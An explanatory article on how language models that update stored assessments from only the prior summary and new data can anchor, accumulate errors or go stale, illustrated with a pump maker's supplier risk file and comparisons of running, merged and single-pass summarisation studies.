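# Anchoring and error accumulation when language models update stored assessments

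## What it means to update a stored assessment

Many organisations keep a written judgment about something that changes, such as a customer's tastes, a borrower's credit or the state of a legal case. Increasingly, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, drafts that judgment and revises it when new information comes in. Usually the model reads the last judgment and the latest data and writes a new judgment, because rereading everything each time costs more. If the first version contained a mistake and nobody checks the original records, the mistake can survive every later revision. People who build such systems need to know how often that happens, how it happens, and when to start again from the original records, but the evidence is mixed.

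The *evidence log* is the collection of original records, such as reports, transcripts and measurements. The model first reads the log as it stands at an early date and writes a summary, score or verdict, which the system saves as the *stored assessment*. When new data arrive, the system performs an *update*, in which it gives the model the stored assessment and the new data, but not the rest of the log, and replaces the old assessment with the model's output. The alternative is *full recomputation*, in which the model makes a new assessment from the whole evidence log without seeing the old one.

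In *UserGPT Technical Report*, Xuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba propose a scheme of this kind for shoppers. Their model turns years of a person's purchases, food orders and travel bookings into a narrative profile a few hundred tokens (word fragments) long. Under the scheme, which they call incremental profiling, the model processes the person's complete history once, offline. After that it receives only the previous summary and the recent behaviour, and writes a new summary from them. A significant event, such as a new shipping address, triggers an update at once, and a timer triggers others, perhaps weekly, to catch gradual changes. The main reason for the scheme is cost. They calculate that reprocessing years of history to add one new day is more than 99% redundant computation, which a platform with hundreds of millions of users cannot afford. They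 also note that old data in a long history can dilute a recent change that matters. They present the scheme as a future direction and report no test of it, so the paper is evidence of why people want to update stored profiles, but not of how well updating works.

Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *User Profile with Large Language Models*, express the same pattern as a probability. They train a model to predict the updated profile from the existing profile and the new text about the person. The formula does not include the text that the existing profile was based on, so the model cannot use that text to fill gaps or correct errors in the profile.

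Suppose a pump manufacturer buys its castings from one supplier and keeps a risk file on it. Each month for a year, a report arrives covering deliveries, invoices, inspections and news. The reports are the evidence log and the risk file is the stored assessment. In January the model writes the file from the first report. Each month after that, it gets the file and the new report and updates the file. In December it also writes a verdict on the year, but it has the first eleven reports only through its own earlier summaries.

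### When updating loses nothing

Updating a stored assessment does not have to go wrong. Statisticians have long known of a case in which updating gives exactly the same answer as full recomputation, and the conditions for that case are a good guide to what can fail when they do not hold.

Let θ stand for the quantity in question, here the supplier's underlying rate of late deliveries, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the monthly data. A belief about θ is then a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible rate. People call the distribution before new data the prior and the one after it the posterior. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has this recursive form:

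p(θ | y₁, …, yₖ) ∝ p(yₖ | θ) × p(θ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The last factor is last month's posterior, which now serves as the prior. The factor before it is the probability of this month's data at each possible rate. The sign ∝ means that the product must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. All the earlier data enter only through the old posterior. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, a textbook on estimation from measurements that arrive over time, point out that the posterior after the final step is exactly what a single pass over all the data would produce. The order of the measurements makes no difference.

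Suppose the supplier makes ten deliveries in January and three are late. If every late rate θ was equally likely beforehand, the posterior is proportional to θ³(1−θ)⁷. In February one of ten deliveries is late, which multiplies the posterior by θ(1−θ)⁹. The product is θ⁴(1−θ)¹⁶, which peaks at 20%. Someone who looked at both months at once, with four late deliveries in twenty, would get the same curve. The file only needs to store the number of late deliveries and the total, because those two numbers determine the curve.

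The example meets two conditions. The file stores the entire posterior as the two counts, and the months are independent given the true rate θ. Someone who already knew θ would learn nothing more about February's late deliveries from January's.

Now suppose that in January the model wrote only "30% of deliveries late", which is true and which most readers would consider a good summary. When February's one in ten arrives, the model can't calculate the correct combined figure because the file doesn't record how many deliveries there were in January.

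| What lay behind "30% late" | New month | Correct combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 late in 10 | 1 in 10 | 4 in 20, or 20% |
| 30 late in 100 | 1 in 10 | 31 in 110, or 28% |
| 300 late in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 301 in 1,010, or 30% |

A model that averages the stored 30% late rate with the new month's 10% gets 20%, which is correct only because both months had ten deliveries. If all ten deliveries in March come on time, averaging again gives 10%, but the actual rate over the three months is four late in thirty, or 13%. Averaging the old figure with the new one gives the latest month as much weight as all the earlier months combined.

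The same problem arises in memory systems for agents, which are programs in which a language model acts over many steps. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of these systems save one definite conclusion for each observation and discard how sure they were of it. In its example, an agent meets a few timeouts from an online service and records that the service has failed, when it may only have been busy. The agent can't recover the discarded doubt from memory, so it needs new evidence, which it may never get because it stops calling a service it believes has failed. The pump maker could make the same mistake if it moved orders away from a supplier marked as unreliable, because it would then receive few deliveries that might show the supplier was reliable.

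*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the argument more generally. Many histories could have produced the same summary, so an agent with only the summary in effect holds a blend of the beliefs that fit each history. In the table above, "30% late" could describe ten deliveries or a thousand, and the reader of the file has to act on some mixture of the two.

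Liao and colleagues' remedy is to store several candidate conclusions, each with its own probability. An observation that supports a conclusion raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, up to a ceiling of 0.99. With p at 0.6 and Δ at 0.5, the result is 0.8. On two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of tasks in a simulated household, this memory had the best average score among the methods they compared, so keeping even a rough record of uncertainty seems much better than keeping none. The method still only approximates the exact rule. Support for a rival conclusion cuts the stored one's probability to 0.25, however much evidence supported it, and Liao and colleagues say that their numbers are not true posteriors over exclusive alternatives.

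Independence can also fail, and in business records it often will. Suppose February's report lists deliveries for the year to date, including January's three late ones. A model that has only the stored assessment and February's report may count them twice. The general form of Bayes' rule can handle overlapping evidence, but it needs the probability of the new data given both θ and the old data, and an update does not have the old data. A model with both reports could at least notice the repetition.

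The recursion above also assumes that θ is constant. But suppliers change carriers, and a rate that held in January may no longer hold by autumn. Särkkä and Svensson handle this by modeling the quantity as taking a small random step between measurements. Before each new measurement, the estimator adds some variance to the old posterior, which gives the new data more weight. So a correct update can include discounting old data, provided one has a reasonable idea of how fast the quantity changes.

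Most stored assessments are paragraphs of prose about many things at once rather than a single rate, and nobody can write down the posterior for "moderate risk, management cooperative". What a summary must keep also depends on the question. Totals of late and punctual deliveries are enough to estimate a constant rate, but telling whether punctuality is improving takes the monthly figures. Prose files therefore can't be exact, and how much they lose has to be measured. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, 2025) tested leading models on five kinds of task, having them carry a written summary of their beliefs from step to step instead of the full history. Performance often suffered, and the summaries left information out or updated it wrongly, as the Bayesian case would lead one to expect. Further training that rewarded summaries for their information content narrowed the gap to models that saw the full history,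 so part of the loss comes from how models write summaries and need not be permanent.

### Three different failures

The December file can become wrong in at least three ways, and it matters which one occurred, though people tend to use "anchoring" for any early error that persists.

*Anchoring* is a pull toward an earlier score or verdict beyond what the evidence behind it justifies. In the earlier example, the file shows 30% from ten January deliveries, ten more in February give 10%, and the right answer is 20%. A model that has both sample sizes and still writes 27% has anchored. An answer of 20% is well above the February figure, but it isn't anchored, because January's deliveries still count. A model that writes 12% has made the opposite mistake and given the old evidence too little weight. Anchoring can happen even when every fact in the file is correct.

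*Error accumulation* is growth in the number or size of errors as each update adds new errors to those it inherits. Suppose the March report records that the supplier and the pump maker dispute two invoices, but the March update shortens this to "two unpaid invoices". In June the model adds "signs of cash-flow trouble" based on that phrase, and in September it raises its estimate of the insolvency risk. The June and September changes are both fair readings of the previous assessment. Only the March report would reveal the careless paraphrase behind them, and the model isn't given that report in later updates.

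*Staleness* occurs when a judgment that was right when made has since become false. In April, the file contains a correct warning that all the castings come from one plant and that a fire there would stop supply. In August, the supplier opens a second plant. The August update lists the opening among recent events but leaves the April warning unchanged, so the file now contains both the news and a warning that is no longer true because of it.

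All three could produce a December risk score that is too high, but a fix for one may not help with another. Hiding the old score from the model might help with the 27%, but it would not fix the error about the unpaid invoices, which is in the text. Full recomputation gives the model a chance to read the March report properly. With the two plants, it brings back both the April and August reports, and the model still has to work out that the August report supersedes the April one. If Xuan and colleagues are right about dilution, a model that rereads a long log may also miss a recent change that an update would have caught.

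### Anchoring in people, and why an old verdict is different

The term anchoring comes from psychology. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *The Irrationality of Price Anchoring* (2011), an online article, quotes Kahneman's later account that the experimenters had built the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, and that even a fair wheel could not have provided any information about the UN. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number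 at hand and adjust too little.

A less famous experiment in the same article is closer to the supplier file. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median guess was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Nobody gave the students an anchor. They presumably did the first few multiplications and anchored on their own partial result. A January assessment of a supplier's whole year is a similar kind of partial result.

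Later studies of people have had less consistent results. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, asked 12,041 researchers to rate the quality of papers they had cited. Some saw the paper's real citation count and others saw a random access code. Before rating the paper, both groups said whether its quality was above or below the number. The random code had a small but statistically significant effect on the ratings, and the citation counts had almost none. An earlier study by the same researchers had found the reverse, though its groups of respondents rated different papers and only typed the code in, without comparing it with the paper's quality. A number's relevance therefore seems to be a poor guide to how strongly it will affect people's ratings.

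In the wheel experiment, any movement toward the number is an error, and the gap between the two groups measures it. A previous verdict, however, came from evidence, and during an update it may be the only trace of that evidence the model has. A model that ignored it would lose the evidence from every month but the last. How close the new verdict should stay to the old one depends on how much evidence the old one was based on. If it was based on ten deliveries, the new verdict should be halfway between 30% and 10%, but if it was based on a thousand, the verdict should hardly move. A small change in the score is therefore not enough to show whether the model gave the old verdict too much weight or the right amount.

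To isolate anchoring bias in language models, experimenters use prior scores that are based on no evidence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used such scores and found a pull toward them in seven of eight models. The paper also mentions research on human raters in which earlier scores helped, because individual ratings were noisy and the anchor steadied them. An old verdict can help a model in the same way, as a second reading of the same material, even when the model has the whole evidence log. But a model that treats the old verdict as new evidence counts the same evidence twice.

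## How early to write the first assessment

In the supplier example, the model writes the risk file in January from a single report. It could instead list the facts and leave the verdict until spring. A buyer who has to place orders in February will want the early verdict, but it is based on ten deliveries, and every later update starts from it. Several experiments are relevant to whether an early verdict does lasting harm. In most of them, the model could reread all the earlier evidence at every step, which is easier than working in a pipeline where it sees only a stored assessment.

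### Answering before the facts are in

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions that models handle well and revealed them one piece at a time. One was a school math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs when some keep melting. The first piece was only the question of how long until he was ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces supplied his speed, the target and the melting rate. A second language model played the user, and nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

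The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: code, database queries, calls to software tools, school math, captions for tables and summaries of document collections. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so information lost in splitting the instruction does not explain the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on an instruction scored only 16% lower, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

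For code and math, Laban and colleagues also sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

| Point in the conversation at which the first full answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

The models that answered early did worse even though they had more attempts. But the models chose when to answer, so the table can't show that waiting caused the better scores. For example, most of the models did worse on code than on math. If they also answered code problems sooner, the type of task would explain part of the trend.

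Another of their tests resembles a comparison between updating and full recomputation. After the last piece, the user restated all the pieces in one message, and the model tried again with the whole conversation still in context. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. When GPT-4o received the pieces as a list with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. The restated list contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point gap probably reflects the influence of the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, scoring 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

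Translation was the one exception, as neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse when the document arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence seldom changes the right translation of an earlier one, but a new fact about a supplier can change the whole verdict. A list of the supplier's deliveries and disputes is more like a translation in this respect, so it is probably safer to write early than a risk rating.

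These models are now old, but the effect also appears in newer ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which covers models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports that accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users revealed or revised their requests during the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that performance also fell in systems that look up documents before answering, though at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

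### Is an early assumption a mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that it is rational for a model to guess early what a typical user wants and offer a provisional answer, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They attribute the trouble instead to how the model reads the user. When someone ignores a wrong answer and just adds another detail, the model often takes this as approval.

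They express the argument as a sum over the possible intentions I behind a conversation C, where R is the response:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor is the model's skill at a well-defined task, and the second is how well it infers what the user wants. They argue that the skill is intact but the inference fails, and that larger models can't fix this because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That explanation doesn't fit the benchmark they used, because the user has given all the information by the final turn, and models do well when they get the same information in one message.

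Their remedy is a separate model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the answering model receives instead of the conversation. The rewriting rules come from comparing failed conversations with the original instructions, using five examples per task. They tested it on four of the six tasks, with the pieces in a logical order.

| Model | Whole instruction at once | Piece by piece | Piece by piece, then rewritten |
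|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 is the mean of GPT-5.2's four task scores. The paper prints 92.7.)

Rewriting recovered roughly 60% of the loss, so much of the failure was not due to a lack of ability. However, the rewriting model was instructed to collect only what the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies. This removes the early answers, so the recovery is also consistent with those answers being the problem. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7.

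Neither paper shows whether answering early is itself harmful. Laban and colleagues did not control when the models answered, and Liu and colleagues did not compare early answers with late ones. The case for early answers also depends on a user reading them and being able to object. In the supplier file, the model that writes February's verdict may be the only reader of January's.

### Controlling when the model answers

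Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, did control when the models saw the question. They cut 1,035 written medical cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models in two ways. In one, the model saw the diagnostic question and the possible answers first, with an instruction to wait until it had enough evidence. In the other, it saw the same pieces in the same order, but the question came last.

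Despite the instruction, more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, against 95.0% when the question came last. But it could revise its answer as evidence arrived, and its final answer was right 94.8% of the time, so answering early did no lasting damage. Med42-70B, an older medical model, recovered less well. Its first answer was right 38.5% of the time and its final answer 68.3%, against 79.0% when the question came last.

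This is the best evidence that a strong model can recover from a bad start, and it seems to conflict with the results on code and math. The kind of answer may explain some of the difference. A model can replace one diagnosis on a list with another, but it tends to build on an existing program or text, and Laban and colleagues found that answers grew longer as models added to their earlier attempts. If so, an early risk score would do less harm than an early narrative. GPT-5-mini also had access to all the evidence when it changed its answer, whereas a model updating a stored assessment does not.

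Some kinds of evidence prompted early answers more than others. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75% of ten-turn cases when laboratory results came near the start, and in 14% when the same results came in the middle. A lawsuit or a failed inspection in January might similarly prompt an early assessment in the supplier's file.

### When later evidence makes no difference

Waiting is useful only if the model uses the information that arrives in the meantime. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. The models read conversations between a nurse and a patient, 425 generated by language models and 50 written by clinicians. The models rated each patient after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint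 (the patient's main reason for coming), and again after each further quarter of the conversation.

The measure was a form of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the completed patient record. They scored lower at every checkpoint when given the conversations, and no higher after the whole conversation than after the first four turns. Asking them to reason at length or follow a plan did not help.

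Srirag and colleagues edited the conversations to test whether the models relied on what the complaint said or on its coming first. Deleting the complaint changed the scores at every checkpoint, while deleting later passages hardly changed them. When the complaint was moved to the end, scores matched those for the version without it until the complaint appeared, then returned to normal for every model. A late complaint would not have restored the scores if whatever came first had fixed them, so the complaint's content seems to matter more than its position. Position may still matter somewhat, because shuffling the turns also changed every model's scores.

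The later turns did contain useful evidence. On 50 of the generated conversations, the researchers let models and three clinicians decide at each checkpoint whether to commit to a rating or wait. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The models could identify warning signs in the later turns. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct rating fell by a factor of two to six over the conversation.

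Each checkpoint used a fresh prompt that did not show the previous rating, so none of this is anchoring as defined earlier. The models gave the complaint too much weight even without a stored verdict. Delaying the verdict would not fix that, and full recomputation might not either.

### How an early impression shapes the evidence

An early view can also affect which records get created. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient with one or more illnesses. One experiment used 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe illnesses. Every patient went through two consultations, one opening with symptoms of the first illness and one with symptoms of the other. GPT-5.6 found the illness behind the opening symptoms 65% of the time and the other one 32% of the time, although it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.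 The gap was narrower for Gemma-4, a smaller open model, at 58% and 41%.

The questions were part of the reason, because the doctor models had been collecting evidence that fitted the opening illness. In a separate analysis of four open models, a fresh model read each transcript without seeing the doctor's hypotheses. Its diagnoses favoured the opening illness by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 at the end, though the second figure is imprecise. Someone who later reread the whole transcript would therefore be working from slanted evidence. Similarly, a pump maker that investigates only the supplier's finances will have little on file about the supplier's machinery.

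But better evidence alone would not have been enough. In another experiment, on patients with two respiratory illnesses, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right pair in 17% of cases when it ran the consultation itself and in 26% when it read the full record. A simple statistical classifier using the same record found the right pair in 79% of cases. Longer questioning did not help much either. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 continue after it would have stopped, most of the diagnoses it added were wrong.

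### Wait, say so, or keep several hypotheses

A designer could let the model record facts from January and ask for a verdict only later. The diagnosis experiments support this if somebody would act on the early verdict, since first answers were much less accurate than answers given at the end. They also suggest that a strong model that can reread the evidence loses little by answering early and revising. Waiting is probably more valuable for a system that discards old reports, but none of these studies tested one. They don't show how many reports are enough, which will depend on how quickly evidence accumulates and how harmful it is to have no rating in the meantime.

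Another option is to store "insufficient evidence" as the verdict and let the model decide when to replace it. In the nearest test, Fang and colleagues told models to wait, and some answered too early while others still gave no answer at the end. Med42-70B answered from the question alone in 99.9% of cases. MedGemma-27B, another medical model, gave no answer in half of the cases in the largest set after seeing all the evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none in 22%. When the question came last, MedGemma-27B gave no answer in 0.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2%. A model might therefore keep a stored "insufficient evidence" after it has enough evidence to replace it, so a fixed rule, such as requiring a rating after 50 deliveries, seems safer than leaving the decision to the model.

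The file could also hold several explanations at once, as in the memory system by Liao, Wang and colleagues described earlier. The *CLIMB* results suggest that asking a model to consider more than one is not enough, so the system may have to keep the list itself. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) assign a probability to each candidate answer and record which candidates each update ruled out. When the user rejects a conclusion, their method scores each earlier update by adding up the probabilities of the candidates it ruled out. Suppose the pump maker learns that the carrier was not to blame for late deliveries, and the remaining possible causes are a lack of capacity at 60%, a cash shortage at 30% and a strike at 10%. If February's update ruled out capacity and strikes, it scores 70%. If March's ruled out only a cash shortage, it scores 30%, so February's is the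 one to check first.

In guessing games played by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this method needed 46–79% fewer exchanges to recover from a wrong guess than the best alternative tested. The alternatives did not include full recomputation, because the restart option discarded the user's answers as well as the model's conclusions. The method also requires a complete list of candidates, a right answer that stays the same, and an event that reveals the mistake. An assessment of why a supplier delivers late may not meet these conditions, since the cause may be one that nobody listed in January, and it may change by June.

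## Running summaries, merged summaries and single-pass summaries

No matter when the model writes its first assessment, it must condense a growing evidence log into a short text. The three common procedures for doing this differ in how often the model rewrites an old fact and whether it still has access to the record that fact came from.

The supplier file is a *running summary*, which the model revises with each new report. When the summary gets too long, an extra step can compress it. With *merged summaries*, the model summarises each report separately, then combines the summaries in groups until one is left. Twelve monthly summaries might become four quarterly ones and then one for the year. In a *single pass*, the model reads all twelve reports at once and writes one summary.

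| | Running summary | Merged summaries | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads to write the year's summary | November's summary and December's report | Four quarterly summaries | All twelve reports |
| Times the model has written out a January fact by then | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| When it can check that fact against January's report | Only in January | Only while summarising January | While writing the year's summary |

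Each rewrite can lose or distort facts. Suppose, for illustration, that the model spoils a given fact 5% of the time when it writes it out, and that a spoiled fact is never recovered. A January fact then has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of reaching December intact in a running summary, 86% with merging and 95% in a single pass. Later facts are more likely to survive in the running summary because they are rewritten fewer times, and the average over all twelve months is 73%. The real error rates will differ between procedures, since finding a fact among twelve reports is probably harder than copying it from a short summary. But a single pass would have to spoil more than 27% of the facts to do worse on average than the running summary in this example.

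An error can also affect how the model reads other reports. In a running summary, the model sees the mistaken phrase "two unpaid invoices" each time it reads a new report. Merging keeps the phrase out of the other monthly summaries, though the error can still spread when the model combines them. But merging also means that the model reads each report without any background. If June's report says only that the dispute is over, the model can't identify the dispute without March's report.

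### From novels to conversations

These procedures became popular because early language models could not fit a long document into one prompt. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by merging summaries of their parts. About 5% of the summaries were as good as human-written ones. People could judge each step quickly without reading the book, because the input to each step was short. But a merged summary can be faithful to its inputs and still be wrong about the book if one of those inputs was wrong.

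Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, used a running summary as the memory of a chatbot. After each session i, the model computes

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P)

where Sᵢ is the session's dialogue, Mᵢ₋₁ is the previous memory and P is a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for an updated description of the user and the bot in at most 20 sentences. The earlier sessions are not among the inputs.

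The five-session conversations were short enough for the models to read in full, so the researchers could compare the two approaches. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave replies based on the running summary an average of 82.4 out of 100, against 75.3 for replies based on the whole history. A summary can therefore be more useful to a model than the full record, at least for chatting. But these scores are weak evidence of whether the memory was accurate. Replies based on memory written by people matched the reference replies about as well as replies based on the generated memory (20.46 against 20.48 on a measure of word overlap).

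They also checked the final memory by hand in 100 conversations and found three types of error.

| Error | Share of content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 2.7% | The bot walks to work in order to see animals |
| Wrong relationships | 3.2% | The user "gave in" to a cat, when she had given in to her daughters |
| Missing details | 3.9% | The user likes watching TV, with no mention of the film she had praised |

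Assigning these categories takes some judgement, because the bot had in fact said that it walked to work "so I see animals". Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the summaries are trustworthy, which seems fair for five sessions. But they checked only the last memory, so their figures don't show whether an error had survived since the first session or came from the last update.

### Less coherent but more detailed

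*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's running and merged summaries of 100 recently published books. Four annotators read the summaries but not the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote down what confused them. They marked 840 errors in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. When annotators later reviewed marks on books they had not annotated, they agreed with about 80% of the marks.

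The researchers sorted the errors into eight types: three kinds of missing details (about a person or thing, an event, or a cause), sudden jumps, irrelevant details, language errors, contradictions and repetition. Missing details about a person or thing were the most common, with 7.3 errors per 100 sentences in running summaries and 3.7 in merged ones. Merged summaries had fewer errors of every type except contradictions, where the rates were almost equal (0.97 for running summaries and 1.03 for merged ones). Merging therefore seems to help mainly with missing details and repetition.

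Chang and colleagues then automated the check. BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of the eight errors.

| Model and size of each piece of text | Merged | Running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 2,048 tokens | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

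The two rows for Claude 2 suggest that the number of updates was a large part of the problem. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, so the smaller pieces required more than 90 steps and the larger ones about three. With about three steps, the running summary was as coherent as the merged one. But in the example that the researchers examined closely, the summaries from larger pieces left out important material from the start and middle of the book, including the whole story of the family's first generation. The comparison is a reason to update the supplier file quarterly rather than weekly if nobody needs it in between.

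The annotators preferred running summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons, and merged summaries in 11%. Overall, they preferred merged summaries, but only by 54% to 44%. In a risk file, the extra detail may justify some awkward prose.

These results don't show whether an early factual mistake persists. The annotators and GPT-4 judged each summary without the book, so a summary that repeated the same false statement throughout could get a perfect score. Chang and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, but they noticed errors in summaries from every procedure they tried. One GPT-4 summary gave a character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another.

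### Returning the sources to the merging step

Merging can also carry errors forward, since the model combines summaries without seeing the text behind them. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that it can amplify hallucinations, or statements that the source does not support. To counter this, they give the merging model passages from the source along with the summaries. In the most successful version, a separate program picks key sentences from each part of the document. At the next level, it selects again from the sentences it has already chosen, so the model always has some original wording, though a smaller share of it at each level.

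They tested this on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. The first two columns below show, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well the facts in the larger model's summaries matched those in human experts' summaries. The last column comes from a manual check of one novel.

| Procedure | Court documents | Novels | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
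| Single pass, with overlong texts cut short | 41.5 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 48.2 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging with source sentences added | 49.7 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Merging source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Adding the source sentences to the summaries helped, but replacing the summaries with them made the results worse, because the model focused on minor scenes and missed the broader story. Automatic scores that compared the summaries with the source gave a different ranking. On one of them, plain merging scored 57.8 on novels, while a version that merged only cited passages scored 78.4. The second version's summaries matched the experts' far less well, so a summary can stick closely to the source and still leave out what matters.

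The evidence for amplification itself is weak. Ou and Lapata did not count errors before and after each merge, and in the one novel they checked by hand, plain merging was about as accurate as a single pass. The single pass was also at a disadvantage, because the model never saw the end of the longest documents. The remedy still makes sense for the supplier file. If the sentence about the disputed invoices accompanies March's summary, a later step can correct "unpaid", but only if the program selected that sentence.

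### What rewriting does on its own

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied repeated rewriting without new information. They had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. After each round, another model broke the result into claims and checked them against the original. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round through Thai, a bus had been fined after a large rock fell from it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

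The factual accuracy of news articles fell roughly five times as fast when they were translated through Thai as through French, which generally lowered accuracy the least. Chains through four languages, with two models taking turns at random, did worst, with only about 5% of claims still correct after ten rounds. However, each of those rounds involved five translations rather than two, so some of the faster decline reflects the extra rewriting. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Two models together did worse than either alone through French, but through Thai their result fell between the two.

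Rephrasing in English is closer to updating a running summary. The models also lost facts when they rephrased 30 articles, even though they were instructed to preserve the full meaning.

A stricter prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or change anything slowed the loss. So did a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A designer can easily copy both measures. But the errors from the first two rounds seem to have stayed, so a stable text is not necessarily correct.

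These chains are a poor guide to how fast a supplier file would lose accuracy, because the models were small (seven to nine billion parameters) and received no new evidence between rounds. A later report might repeat January's delivery figures, giving the model a chance to correct them, but it might also contain new information that the model could confuse with them.

### Running summaries on current models

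Newer models have not made the problem go away. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated a personal assistant over 50 conversations, about 122,000 tokens in all. They planted facts in the first eight conversations and checked whether they were still in memory at the end. In one of the memory systems, the model rewrote a running summary after every conversation. (Other systems kept lists of notes.)

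By the end, the running summary had lost 56% of the checked facts with GPT-6 Luna and 60% with Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 22%, though on fewer simulated histories, so a newer model does not necessarily keep more facts in its summary. A variant that kept the latest conversation word for word and summarised only the older ones lost even more, 97% with GPT-6 Luna and 88% with Claude Haiku 5.5. When the models could read the entire history, GPT-6 Luna answered 94% of the questions about such facts correctly and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97%. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, answered only 8% correctly.

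Part of the loss comes from the length limit. The prompt told the model to preserve every name, number and list item while using only about 2% as many words as the original history. If the summary was still more than 10% too long after a second attempt, the program cut off the end. Zhu and colleagues traced one fact, a favourite cosmetics brand that the user mentioned once, in the fourth conversation. The line about it moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%, and it disappeared during a run of five updates that all had the end cut off. They don't report how many of the other losses happened this way. A designer who sets a length limit should at least have the model choose what to drop, rather than let the program discard whatever comes last.

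A missing fact can also lead the model to give a false answer. In another case, the user's budgeting app worked with one bank and an acquaintance's app with another. The running summary dropped the user's bank and kept the acquaintance's, and the model then named the acquaintance's bank as the user's. A supplier file could fail the same way if it lost the supplier's own late rate but kept a competitor's.

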